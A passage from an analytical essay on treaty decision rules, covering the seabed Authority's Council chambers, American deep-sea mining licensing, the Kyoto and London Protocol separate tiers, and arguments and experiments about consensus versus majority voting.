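Four Council seats go to large consumers or importers of the metals, four to the states that have invested most in seabed mining, and four to major exporters that mine the metals on land. Each of these three groups forms a chamber. Another six seats go to developing states with special interests, such as island or landlocked countries, and 18 are allocated for geographical balance. The developing states among those 24 members form a fourth chamber, and the rest belong to none. A substantive decision needs two thirds of the votes and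 fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it.

Suppose the Council votes on a special inspection of one contractor's ships. All 36 members vote, with 30 in favour and six against, so the proposal has more than the 24 votes needed for a two-thirds majority. If two of the opponents sit in each of the three four-member chambers, the inspection goes ahead, because two out of four is not a majority. If three of the opponents sit in the investors' chamber, that chamber has voted three to one against, and the proposal fails despite its 30 votes. The developing states can block a decision in the same way, but they would need more votes, for example 11 in a chamber of 20.

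The United States could not use this veto alone. It would have to persuade two of the other three states in the consumers' chamber.

For mining applications, by contrast, the voting rule favours the applicant. An elected body of experts, the Legal and Technical Commission, first examines the company's plan. If it recommends approval, the Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber. Two investors could therefore block a rejection that the other 34 members supported, because their chamber would be split two against two. If the Council doesn't act within 60 days, the plan normally counts as approved. With one ally in its chamber, the United States could have protected any American application that the experts had recommended.

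The Convention still requires consensus in the Council, with no fallback vote, for mining regulations, rules on sharing the proceeds and amendments to Part XI. The table assumes that all 36 members vote.

| Council decision | What it takes | Fewest members who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question of substance | Two thirds of the votes, with no chamber opposed | Three, in one four-member chamber |
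| Rejecting a plan that the experts recommend | Two thirds of the votes and a majority in every chamber | Two, in one four-member chamber |
| Mining regulations, sharing of proceeds, amendments to Part XI | Consensus | One |

If the United States took its seat, it could therefore block the mining regulations by itself, which no single member of the test ban commission can do.

The negotiators foresaw that consensus might hold up the regulations. A state whose company wants to mine can ask the Council to finish them within two years, and if the Council misses the deadline, it must consider the company's application anyway. Lawyers disagree over whether the Council could then reject the application. Nauru made such a request in 2021 and the deadline passed in 2023, but the Council was still negotiating the regulations in July 2026.

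### Membership with an expiry date

The Agreement also gave governments time to persuade their parliaments. States could apply it provisionally from November 1994, and those that had not ratified it when it entered into force could stay in the Authority as provisional members. Provisional members had the same rights and duties as other members, including the duty to pay an assessed contribution and the right to sponsor a company's application for exploration.

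Unlike a signatory's membership in the test ban commission, this status had a time limit. It lasted until 16 November 1996, and the Council could extend it by up to two years for a state making good-faith efforts to become a party. The United States had signed the Agreement in July 1994, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate with the Convention that October. The Senate did not vote, and the United States lost its membership on 16 November 1998, after using the full extension. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee endorsed the treaty in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on it.

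As an observer, the United States could still speak, but it could no longer sit on the Council or sponsor a company. American companies could still take part through a country that had joined the treaty, as Lockheed Martin did through a British subsidiary.

The time limit on provisional membership kept a state that had not ratified from holding a veto over the mining regulations for decades. It also left the Authority with little to offer or withhold when American policy changed. In Vienna, by contrast, a state that turns against the treaty still has a vote and a seat that it could lose.

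### American permits for the international seabed

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to speed up seabed mining permits in American waters and beyond. Beyond American waters, the government relies on the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which Congress passed in 1980 as a stopgap while states were negotiating the Convention. On 21 January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the Act, published a rule that lets a company apply for an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit together. In the rule, NOAA also formally claims authority to issue both for the international seabed, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026).

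The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary the next day. In *NOAA Determines TMC USA's Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance* (2026), the firm said it wants to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, up from 25,000 in its first application of April 2025, and estimated that the area holds 619 million tonnes of nodules. Parts of this area overlap with areas that two of its other subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources (sponsored by Nauru) and Tonga Offshore Mining (sponsored by Tonga), are exploring under contracts with the Authority. The firm therefore holds exploration rights under the treaty while asking a state outside the treaty for permission to mine. Three other companies have applied to NOAA for exploration licences in the zone.

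By mid-November 2026 the United States had issued no permit for commercial mining on the international seabed, though some reports make the process sound further along. Despite its title, Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) describes only a certification in May, which allowed NOAA to start the environmental review of a separate exploration application. Two conservation groups sued in September over NOAA's certification of an exploration application from TMC. They argue that the agency withheld documents the public was entitled to see, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

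NOAA had not yet certified The Metals Company's application to mine and expected to decide on certification by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). A draft environmental statement, public comments and a final statement would have to follow before any decision on the permit, as Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* explains. The company hoped for its permit by the end of March 2027. A senior NOAA official was more cautious and promised a first commercial permit within 12 months, according to Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, a sympathetic account from an industry conference.

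The leases that the Trump administration awarded in November 2026 cover 31.5 million acres of US federal waters, as Tomassoni (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*. The Authority has no jurisdiction there, so a company can hold such a lease without conflict with Part XI.

### The inquiry into the contractors

The Authority cannot give orders to NOAA, but it has contracts with The Metals Company's two subsidiaries. In 2025 its Council asked the Legal and Technical Commission to investigate whether contractors were breaking their obligations. The main reason was The Metals Company's turn to the American system, according to *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman. The Council also insisted on due process, including a real chance for the contractors and their sponsoring states to respond.

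Both subsidiaries then challenged the way the Authority was conducting the inquiry before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that hears disputes about mining in the Area. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, describes these as the first contentious cases brought before the Chamber. On 18 July 2026 the Chamber ordered provisional measures, which apply until it decides the case, and asked for reports on the Authority's compliance. It did not rule on whether the contractors had broken their obligations or whether the inquiry had been unfair.

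The orders made the Authority more careful about fair procedure without interrupting its work. ICAS's *Beyond the Mining Code*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, reaches the same conclusion. On 24 July the Council adopted a decision asking for the first compliance report by the end of August. The decision gave the Commission until the close of the 2027 session to provide the contractors with the relevant information about the inquiry, so a quick finding against them is unlikely.

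That same July the Council extended Nauru Ocean Resources' exploration contract, along with a German and a Chinese one. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records France, Germany and others saying that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. Greenpeace objected that data collected under the Nauru contract had gone into the American application. The Council had limited grounds to refuse, because the 1994 Agreement requires it to extend a contract if the contractor has made efforts in good faith but could not reach the mining stage for reasons beyond its control. Negotiators included this protection to attract investors, and it now helps a company that is preparing to mine outside the Authority.

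An American delegate, speaking in the debate as an observer, defended US environmental standards and told the Council that the United States had so far only announced that it had received applications. This was incomplete, since NOAA had already certified one of the firm's exploration applications in May, though no licence had followed.

### Whether Part XI binds a state outside it

The American legal argument starts from the basic rule of treaty law that a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The United States is not a party to the Convention, so Part XI does not bind it. It regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing or laying cables, and licenses its citizens to do it under the 1980 Act. The Act disclaims any sovereignty over the seabed, so in the American view a licence takes nothing that belongs to others.

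Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, replied in March 2025 that any unilateral mining would violate international law. The argument is that the ban on appropriating the Area has become customary law and so also binds states outside the treaty. The United States voted in 1970 for a General Assembly declaration that the seabed is the common heritage of mankind, and nearly every country has since accepted Part XI. American lawyers can answer that the declaration left the rules to a future treaty, and that a custom does not bind a state that has objected to it from the start. Near-universal membership is also weaker evidence of custom than it looks, because states that obey Part XI may only be keeping a treaty they ratified.

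The United States never signed the Convention, but it signed the Agreement in 1994 and so took on the interim duty of a signatory. Licensing mines outside the Authority could well breach that duty if it still applies. The government might reply that the duty has ended because its conduct since 2025 has made clear that it does not intend to become a party.

Members may have more effect by meeting their own obligations. Part XI forbids them to recognise rights to minerals taken from the Area outside its rules. The Metals Company is Canadian, Canada is a party, and the company is considering existing processing plants overseas, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). If ports, refiners and buyers in member states refused the nodules, an American permit would be worth much less, whatever a court decided about the United States.

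### The opinion that the Assembly did not request

In July 2026, Carvalho proposed that the Assembly ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion on mining by states outside the Convention. One of her three draft questions was whether the ban on appropriation had become customary law. The other two concerned members' duties not to recognise claims to the Area or rights over minerals taken from it.

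In the debate as reported by Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 30 July 2026* (2026), no member defended American licensing, but members disagreed about whether to send questions to the Chamber. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Norway and Jamaica called the request premature, complaining that they had too little time and that members had not helped draft the questions. The African Group and Germany supported the idea in principle but wanted more work on the wording. Russia backed the request and accused the United States of undermining the Authority. China supported it in principle and wanted the Chamber to say outright whether a non-party that mines unilaterally breaks international law.

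On 31 July the Assembly's president concluded there was no consensus, and the Assembly did not request an opinion. Malta is to lead work on draft questions between sessions and collect members' views for the 2027 session. The collection will include no recommendations and will not prejudge whether the Authority needs an opinion.

The United States, as an observer, could not have caused this outcome. The members could also have voted. If all 85 member states at the meeting had been entitled to vote and had done so, a two-thirds majority would have taken 57 votes. The Bulletin mentions no call for a vote. The reasons governments gave were about time and procedure, which were plausible for a proposal that reached them late, though some may have wanted to avoid a confrontation with Washington.

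### What the concessions achieved

Judged only by what the United States has done, the concessions failed. The other states removed the production ceilings, the compulsory sale of technology and the duty to finance the Enterprise, and they reserved a Council seat for the United States, which it has never taken up as a party. Three decades later, the United States has still not ratified the treaty and is preparing to license mining without the Authority.

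The other seven countries in the 1984 arrangement had been free to join the Convention since 1982 but had stayed out. Germany then ratified it in October 1994, Italy in 1995, France, Japan and the Netherlands in 1996, Britain in 1997 and Belgium in 1998. Only one country in the group that might have built a rival system remained outside. The Authority had 130 members by November 1998, and by July 2026 it had 172 member states as well as the European Union and a few others. The end of the Cold War probably helped, and the seven governments also wanted the Convention's rules on fishing and navigation. But those rules had been available for 12 years, so the timing suggests that the changes to Part XI made the difference.

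The other industrial states have also stayed with the Authority since the United States turned away from it. In July 2026 members unanimously reaffirmed the Authority's exclusive right to regulate mining in the Area, and France went further, saying that unilateral mining falls outside international law. This is consistent with the view that the concessions won over every industrial state except the United States.

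The revisions to Part XI failed to secure American ratification mainly because the negotiators had satisfied the White House but not enough of the Senate. Clinton signed the Agreement, and his successor, George W. Bush, also urged the Senate to approve the treaty. But 34 senators can block ratification, and in 2012 that many said they would vote against it. Many of them objected to any international body with power over American companies or a claim to royalties from them. No revision of Part XI could have met that objection without abolishing the Authority.

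Developing countries made most of the concessions, giving up the promised technology and the money for the Enterprise. In 2026 the Enterprise still had only an interim director-general, and its approved budget for 2027 and 2028 together is $794,500. The Authority sets aside part of the seabed for the Enterprise and for developing states, and applications under American law now overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of it.

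## The view that willing states should go ahead in a separate tier: climate and ocean dumping

The states that rewrote Part XI made their concessions before they knew whether the United States would ratify. A separate tier avoids that risk because the willing states put the stricter rule in their own agreement and leave the older treaty unchanged.

Supporters say a separate tier is fair to both sides because the opponent can't block a rule that won't bind it, and the willing states don't have to weaken the rule to get the opponent's signature. The opponent also keeps its seat in the wider body, where it continues to pay, report and negotiate, and it can join the tier later if its politics change. In the hypothetical commission of five states, A, B, C and D would build the monitoring station under their own agreement, and E would stay in the commission.

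A separate tier works better for problems that the willing states can solve on their own. Four states can run a monitoring station without a fifth, but they will struggle to limit climate change if the fifth produces a third of their combined emissions. Their industries may also lose business to competitors in the fifth state. The climate regime tried a separate tier under roughly those conditions.

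### Two climate treaties and one conference

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) obliges its parties to report their emissions and cooperate against dangerous warming, but sets no binding limits. The US Senate approved it by 92 votes to 0, and the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify it, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the parties concluded that the industrial countries' commitments were inadequate and opened talks on a stricter agreement.

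The result was the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997. It limited each industrial country's emissions, with the aim of bringing their combined emissions at least 5% below the 1990 level in 2008 to 2012. It set no limits for developing countries, including China and India.

The Protocol's text, as printed in UNFCCC (1998), allows only parties to the Convention to join, and a state that leaves the Convention also leaves the Protocol. The two treaties share a secretariat, and under Article 13 the Convention's annual conference also serves as the meeting of the Protocol's parties. Only those parties decide on Protocol matters, but other members of the Convention may take part as observers. If one of the conference's elected officers comes from a state outside the Protocol, the Protocol's parties elect a replacement for Protocol business. Article 15 applies the same rules to the two subsidiary bodies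 that prepare decisions.

Suppose that in the morning the conference discusses how all countries should report their emissions. This is a Convention matter, so the American delegate can object and prevent consensus. In the afternoon the same delegates discuss the clean development mechanism, a Kyoto scheme that lets industrial countries earn credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries. The American delegate can still ask to speak and criticise the draft, but can no longer prevent consensus by objecting.

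The Kyoto parties have used this separation in practice. The UNFCCC record of their 2013 session shows that they adopted their own decisions on the mechanism and on the Adaptation Fund, which helps vulnerable countries cope with climate change.

### A voting rule that nobody adopted

Keeping the opponent out of Kyoto decisions mattered more because the Convention has no general rule allowing a vote when consensus fails. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, traces this to a quarrel before the first conference. The secretariat had drafted ordinary UN rules of procedure, and draft rule 42 allowed a two-thirds vote if attempts at consensus failed. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters insisted on consensus for all substantive decisions. American lobbyists linked to fossil fuel and car companies advised them, sometimes by passing notes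 to delegates during the meeting.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported from Berlin that the oil exporters wanted any protocol to be adopted by consensus. In a second dispute, the United States, France and other donors wanted consensus on financial decisions, while developing countries wanted to vote on them.

The Convention requires the parties to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, so the states that opposed voting could block rule 42, the voting rule. The parties have applied the rest of the draft rules since 1995. They can still amend the Convention by a three-quarters vote and vote on a few procedural matters, but they decide nearly everything else by consensus.

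The separate tier prevented the United States from contesting every decision on how to carry out the Kyoto Protocol, as it could have done if those decisions had needed the agreement of all the Convention's parties. Kyoto's parties still had to deal with one another's objections, because the Protocol borrowed the Convention's procedures and its members also worked by consensus.

### How the American absence affected Kyoto

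President Clinton signed the Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, which had already voted 95 to 0 against accepting limits that developing countries did not share. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, but the United States remained a party to the Convention.

The Protocol could enter into force only after at least 55 parties to the Convention had ratified it, including industrial countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States alone accounted for 36.1%. The table shows, from official figures, how much the remaining industrial countries could count toward the 55%.

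| Industrial countries outside the Protocol | Share of 1990 emissions left | Enough for entry into force? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Japan | 55.3% | Yes, barely |
| United States, Australia and Japan | 53.2% | No |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

Australia also stayed out until 2007, so the others needed both Japan and Russia. Both bargained hard. In 2001, for example, the parties nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests, from about 18 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. Russia ratified in late 2004, and the Protocol entered into force in February 2005.

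The United States helped to cause this dilution without voting or objecting. By leaving, it made the remaining large emitters harder to replace, so they could ask for more. A separate tier protects its members from an outsider's veto, but if its rules require a certain share of the world's emissions, ships or money, the outsider's absence gives the remaining members more bargaining power.

### Two tracks to the Paris Agreement

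At their first meeting, in Montreal in 2005, the Kyoto parties put emission limits for the years after 2012 on their own agenda. The United States could only observe. Parties to the Convention held a separate dialogue on long-term action, in which the United States took full part, and turned it into formal negotiations in 2007.

Delegates therefore negotiated future climate policy in two tracks, one under the Kyoto Protocol and one under the Convention. Many industrial countries in the Protocol didn't want to promise further cuts before they knew what the United States and China would do. Developing countries feared that Kyoto's limits would disappear if everyone moved to the Convention track. The two tracks produced a joint package at Cancún in 2010, but each body still adopted its own decisions. In 2011 the parties agreed to negotiate one new agreement for all of them, and they closed both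 tracks the following year.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is also a separate treaty, open only to parties to the Convention. It requires each party to set a target for its own emissions and report on progress, but not to meet the target. President Obama could therefore join without the Senate, arguing that the agreement added no binding obligations that needed its consent. In the final hours of the conference, the Americans had "shall" changed to "should" in the provision that developed countries take the lead with economy-wide targets.

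Keeping the United States in the Convention thus had a benefit and a drawback. American negotiators helped design the Paris Agreement, which nearly every country joined, including China and India. In UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026), Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, still called the United States "instrumental" in creating both the Convention and the Paris Agreement. But the new agreement was looser than Kyoto, partly to suit American law. After years in a separate tier, the parties still adapted the next treaty to the American objection.

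### What the split preserved and what it cost

After 2001 the United States still had to report its emissions under the Convention and remained the largest contributor to the Convention's core budget, typically providing around 22%. It also stayed in the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Meanwhile the Kyoto parties built a working market in emission credits. None of this required the United States to accept Kyoto or the other parties to abandon it.

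Going ahead without some states left a large gap in coverage. By the 1990 figures, Kyoto's limits excluded more than a third of the industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions from the start. The gap widened when Canada withdrew from the Protocol and Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no limits for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. The countries in the official table that still had limits had produced only about 34% of the industrial countries' emissions in 1990. Their share of world emissions was lower still, commonly put at about 15%, because developing countries had no limits and China's emissions had grown rapidly.

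The American absence probably contributed to these departures. Canada's government argued in 2011 that Kyoto could not work without the United States and China. But Canada was also far above its own emissions limit, and China would have been exempt even if the United States had ratified. No one can say how many countries would have stayed if the American position had been different.

The amendment that set the second period's limits needed acceptance by three quarters of the Protocol's parties. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended. The United States had no part in that delay, which shows that a tier of willing states can be slow even when the main opponent has no say.

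### Dumping at sea

The rules on dumping waste in the ocean are a less dramatic example. The London Convention of 1972 bans the dumping of certain harmful materials and lets governments issue permits for others. Its 1996 Protocol reverses this approach by banning the dumping of everything except materials on a short list, such as dredged sediment. The United States belongs to the Convention and signed the Protocol in 1998 but has not ratified it. Because the United States has not opposed the Protocol as it opposed Kyoto, this case is an easier test of cooperation.

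By October 2024 the Convention had 87 parties and the Protocol 55, with 101 states in one or both, according to the London Convention and London Protocol's *Report of the Forty-Sixth Consultative Meeting and the Nineteenth Meeting* (2024). So 41 states belonged to both, 46 only to the Convention and 14 only to the Protocol. A state can join the Protocol without joining the Convention, and the Protocol replaces the Convention's rules for states in both. The Protocol, which is the stricter tier, could therefore continue even if the Convention lost all its members.

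The two groups nevertheless meet together. *Consultative Meetings of Contracting Parties (London Convention 1972)*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, lists twelve annual meetings from 2014 to October 2025, all of them joint. In 2024 an American, Betsy Valente, chaired both bodies. At the end of that year's meeting, the two bodies held separate elections and chose the same three officers for the following year.

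| | Climate: Convention and Kyoto Protocol | Dumping: London Convention and Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the stricter treaty | Only parties to the Convention | Any state |
| Agenda | One for each body | One for both |
| Officers | Protocol parties replace officers from states outside the Protocol | Both bodies choose the same officers, who may come from outside the Protocol |
| Decisions | Protocol parties alone decide on Protocol matters | Protocol parties alone amend the Protocol; both groups decide on joint work |
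| Costs | Shared secretariat, with a separate Kyoto budget item | Shared secretariat within IMO's budget |

The secretariat's work for the two treaties cost IMO £807,752 in 2023. Every two years the Protocol's parties review the budget for administering their treaty, and IMO's Council then considers it as part of the agency's regular budget. The United States contributes to the regular budget as a member of IMO, so it presumably pays a little towards a treaty it has not ratified. The 2024 report records no objection to this.

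### An outsider in the joint work

The 2024 debate on marine geoengineering shows how much influence joint meetings give a state outside the Protocol. Marine geoengineering is the deliberate alteration of the sea to counter climate change, for example by adding iron to the water so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. The Protocol's parties adopted an amendment to regulate such activities in 2013. Six had accepted it by 2024, and Australia became the seventh around the time of that year's meeting. The amendment needs acceptance by two thirds of the parties, or 37 of the 55.

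With the amendment stalled, a legal working group proposed a resolution to confirm which techniques the existing treaties covered. It would also have interpreted the older Convention, so the United States could debate it as a full member. American delegates opposed the resolution for the time being because they first wanted clearer definitions and wording that would not rule out later use of the techniques beyond research. Germany and the Netherlands supported further work on it. The meeting ended with a statement on future work but no resolution.

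The United States did not decide this outcome alone. Britain, which belongs to the Protocol and had accepted the 2013 amendment, also opposed the resolution at that stage, and Japan doubted that the resolution could create new obligations. Still, the episode differs from Kyoto. When members of a stricter tier share an agenda with outsiders and try to settle a question for both treaties, the outsiders regain some of the influence they lost under the separate agreement.

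In return, they get expertise from the United States. American and South African officials jointly led the scientific correspondence group on geoengineering, and the United States reported on research projects and permits in its own waters. This cooperation is useful, and the Protocol does not require the United States to provide it.

The same arrangement may also discourage ratification, because a government that can chair the meeting and help write guidance without ratifying has less reason to spend parliamentary time on the Protocol. German delegates at the 2024 meeting described the low number of Protocol parties as a weakness, and the meeting set up a group to find out why more states had not joined. The London Convention and London Protocol report mentions limited capacity, language barriers and unfinished national legislation in some countries.

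### Leaving the Framework Convention

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 bodies, including the Framework Convention. Under Article 25 of the Convention, a party's withdrawal takes effect a year after the UN Secretary-General receives its written notice. The United States gave notice on 27 February 2026, so its membership ends on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Its second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement had already taken effect on 27 January 2026, a year after the notice recorded in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025).

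When the parties met in Antalya in November 2026, the United States was therefore outside the Paris Agreement but still a party to the Convention. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that eighteen members of the House of Representatives travelled there to call for renewed cooperation. They could not change their country's legal position.

American lawyers disagree about whether a president can leave a treaty that the Senate approved. The Constitution has a procedure for joining treaties but none for leaving them. The question reached the Supreme Court in 1979, but the Court treated it as a political matter and did not settle it. Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, told Carbon Brief that practice and mainstream legal opinion allow a president to withdraw alone.

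Rejoining is equally uncertain. Some scholars think the Senate's 1992 consent still stands, so a future president could deposit a new instrument and the United States would be a party again 90 days later. No court has tested this theory, and other experts expect the Senate would have to approve the Convention again by a two-thirds majority.

The answer also matters for the Paris Agreement, because its negotiators allowed only parties to the Convention to join. President Biden was able to rejoin the Agreement in 2021 with 30 days' notice because the United States had never left the Convention. A future president will have to rejoin the Convention first. The membership condition therefore lets a government that opposes both treaties make it harder for its successors to return to either.

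### Whether the tier only delayed the departure

The formal withdrawal of the United States changed less than the press suggested. In 2025, while still legally a full member, the country failed to report its emissions, stopped paying its contributions and sent no delegation to the annual conference in Brazil.

Critics of separate tiers can take the United States' record on climate treaties as proof that the arrangement protects a wider body only for a time. The United States refused Kyoto's binding limits, then left the Paris Agreement, which let it choose its own target. It later gave notice to leave the underlying climate Convention, which sets no limits, even though the disputed duties were in separate treaties.

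The history supports only part of this argument. The United States stayed in the Convention for almost 25 years after Bush rejected Kyoto, and even the first Trump administration left only the Paris Agreement. The 2026 order also covered dozens of bodies that had nothing to do with climate change, so the structure of the climate treaties can hardly explain the order. A separate tier probably works while a government distinguishes between a rule it dislikes and the cooperation around it, but offers little protection once the government wants to leave both.

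Defenders reply that the stricter agreements continued after the departures. Kyoto entered into force four years after the United States rejected it, and its limits ran until 2020. The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) reports that nearly every country remained committed to the Paris Agreement in January 2026, including Argentina under Javier Milei, an ally of Trump. No other country had announced plans to leave the Convention. Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists promised to cover the American share of the secretariat's budget.

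Joanna Depledge told Carbon Brief that an American exit would have seriously threatened the regime ten years earlier, but no longer did. If she is right, the separate tier gave the other states time to build institutions and industries that could survive without the United States. Biniaz was less optimistic about the negotiations. She pointed out that the Americans had often brokered compromises, and that the remaining parties would still need consensus or something close to it.

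Leaving the treaties does not end American influence either. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against countries and negotiators that supported an IMO plan to cut shipping emissions, and governments postponed the plan. The United States was still a member of IMO, but it could make the same threats over decisions in a body it had left.

The reply is also stronger on the agreements' survival than on emissions. Climate Action Tracker, a research group, estimated that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would add 0.1°C to global warming. In October 2026 a UN report called the United States a big reason the world was losing ground on climate change, according to KSL's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground*.

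## The view that consensus gives the opponent too much power

A separate tier protects the willing states only inside their own agreement. In the wider body, the opponent can still veto whatever needs consensus. People who hold the fourth view would remove this veto. They argue that members who most want every state to keep attending will weaken each proposal until the opponent stops objecting, so the treaty will lose its content even though its members stay.

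Two meetings in 2026 fit this complaint. In May, drafts at the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty referred to Iran's non-compliance, North Korea's nuclear programme and a new treaty to limit Russian and American arsenals. Negotiators removed all three references, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), but the conference still adopted nothing. In November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus, extended talks on a possible accord on autonomous weapons by two years. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that most countries supported work toward a new treaty and that campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker outcome.

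### The law of the least ambitious programme

Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, gave the argument its best-known form in a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. He assumed that a decision needs the consent of every state it applies to, and that each government judges a proposal only by the gains and losses it expects for itself. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, quote his conclusion that states will then adopt only measures "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

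Suppose five states each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year and want to agree on the same limit for each state. State A wants a limit of 50 tonnes, B 60, C 70, D 80 and E 95. Each would accept a looser limit than it wants rather than have no agreement, but would refuse a stricter one.

| Rule | Strictest limit that can pass | Total emissions if all obey | Total if outvoted states carry on as before |
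|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 95 tonnes | 475 tonnes | Nobody is outvoted |
| Four votes out of five | 80 tonnes | 400 tonnes | 420 tonnes |
| Simple majority | 70 tonnes | 350 tonnes | 410 tonnes |

Consensus cuts total emissions by only 5%, although four of the five states wanted a cut of at least 20%. If those four outvote the fifth, E, and it ignores the decision, emissions still fall by 16%. The total would exceed the consensus result only if E's emissions rose above 155 tonnes, which could happen if polluting industries moved there to escape the limit.

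Underdal later narrowed the law to pivotal states, those that an agreement cannot do without. Hovi and Sprinz add that the law describes new agreements better than existing ones. A veto helps whichever state prefers the existing rule, which may be the more ambitious one. If a limit of 70 tonnes is already in force and changing it takes consensus, A can stop E from loosening it. In 1996 and 1997, for example, the British government proposed curbing the powers of the European Court of Justice, but the change needed unanimity among the members of the European Union, and the proposal failed.

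The least enthusiastic state may also give way. When European governments negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants in the 1980s, Britain wanted the weakest limits. The others compensated Britain's allies until Britain was the only one still opposed, and it then accepted the limits, although it could have vetoed them. But talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled under the same unanimity rule, and governments agreed on an ambitious standard only after they switched to majority voting.

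### Deep and shallow agreements

A body that has weakened its rules can still report that its members obey them. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually keep their treaty commitments. They attributed failures more often to unclear wording, lack of means or lack of time than to deliberate cheating, and concluded that other states should help rather than punish those that fall short.

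George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied to the earlier paper in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They suspected that states comply so well because most treaties require little of them. They called an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the more enforcement the others need.

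In the example, all five states obey the consensus limit and together cut 25 tonnes. If D and E ignore a limit of 70 tonnes adopted by simple majority, only three of the five comply, but those three cut 90 tonnes. A report on compliance would rank the consensus limit higher, even though it leads to a smaller cut.

Defenders of consensus reply that few international bodies can force a state to do anything. Governments usually check with their ministries and industries that they can meet a limit before accepting it. A government that has been outvoted can tell its parliament that foreigners imposed the rule. If it then disobeys the rule, states that voted in favour but compete with it may do the same.

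This reply is weaker the further the opponent's position is from the others', because its veto then does them more harm. With the numbers above, consensus does better than a simple majority only if all five states abandon the limit of 70. If E wanted a limit of 85 instead of 95, consensus would bring the total down to 425 tonnes. A simple majority would then do worse as soon as C joined D and E in ignoring the limit, because the total would be 440 tonnes.

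Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in a later paper that states can reach deeper cooperation if a small, committed group starts and admits others as they become willing. Their argument gives members a reason to accept an opponent leaving, if it can return on the group's terms.

### What players do when they must all agree

Economists have compared decision rules in public goods games. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot, which grows and pays out equally to everyone. The group earns most if all players contribute everything, but each player earns more by keeping the money. Without further rules, players typically contribute about half of their money at first and much less by the end.

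Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), let players in groups of four create an organization that made each member put all 20 of their tokens into a shared pot. In one version, every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each player in the group. Players first chose whether to join, and the organization started work only if everyone who had joined agreed.

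| Members of the organization | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 tokens |
| Three | 24 tokens | 44 tokens |
| All four | 32 tokens | – |

The table leaves out running costs and assumes that outsiders contribute nothing. Three members would earn more by going ahead than by giving up, but players often refused to set up an organization that let an outsider profit from it. Most of the organizations they did set up included the whole group, so everyone contributed 100%.

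Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt tested the entry rule directly in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (2013). Under one rule, everybody had to join before the organization could start. Another required only some of the players, and a third required everybody at first but allowed fewer if that failed. Unanimity worked best, since the two looser rules did not lead players to form more organizations and allowed free riding. In the table above, a player who refuses to join the other three gets 44 tokens if the others can go ahead anyway, but only 20 if they cannot.

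The rules of an experiment by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2010), came close to imposing Underdal's law. Each member of a coalition proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal bound them all. These minimums were more modest than the contribution that was best for the members as a group, but more players joined than when that contribution was prescribed, and more of the public good was provided as a result.

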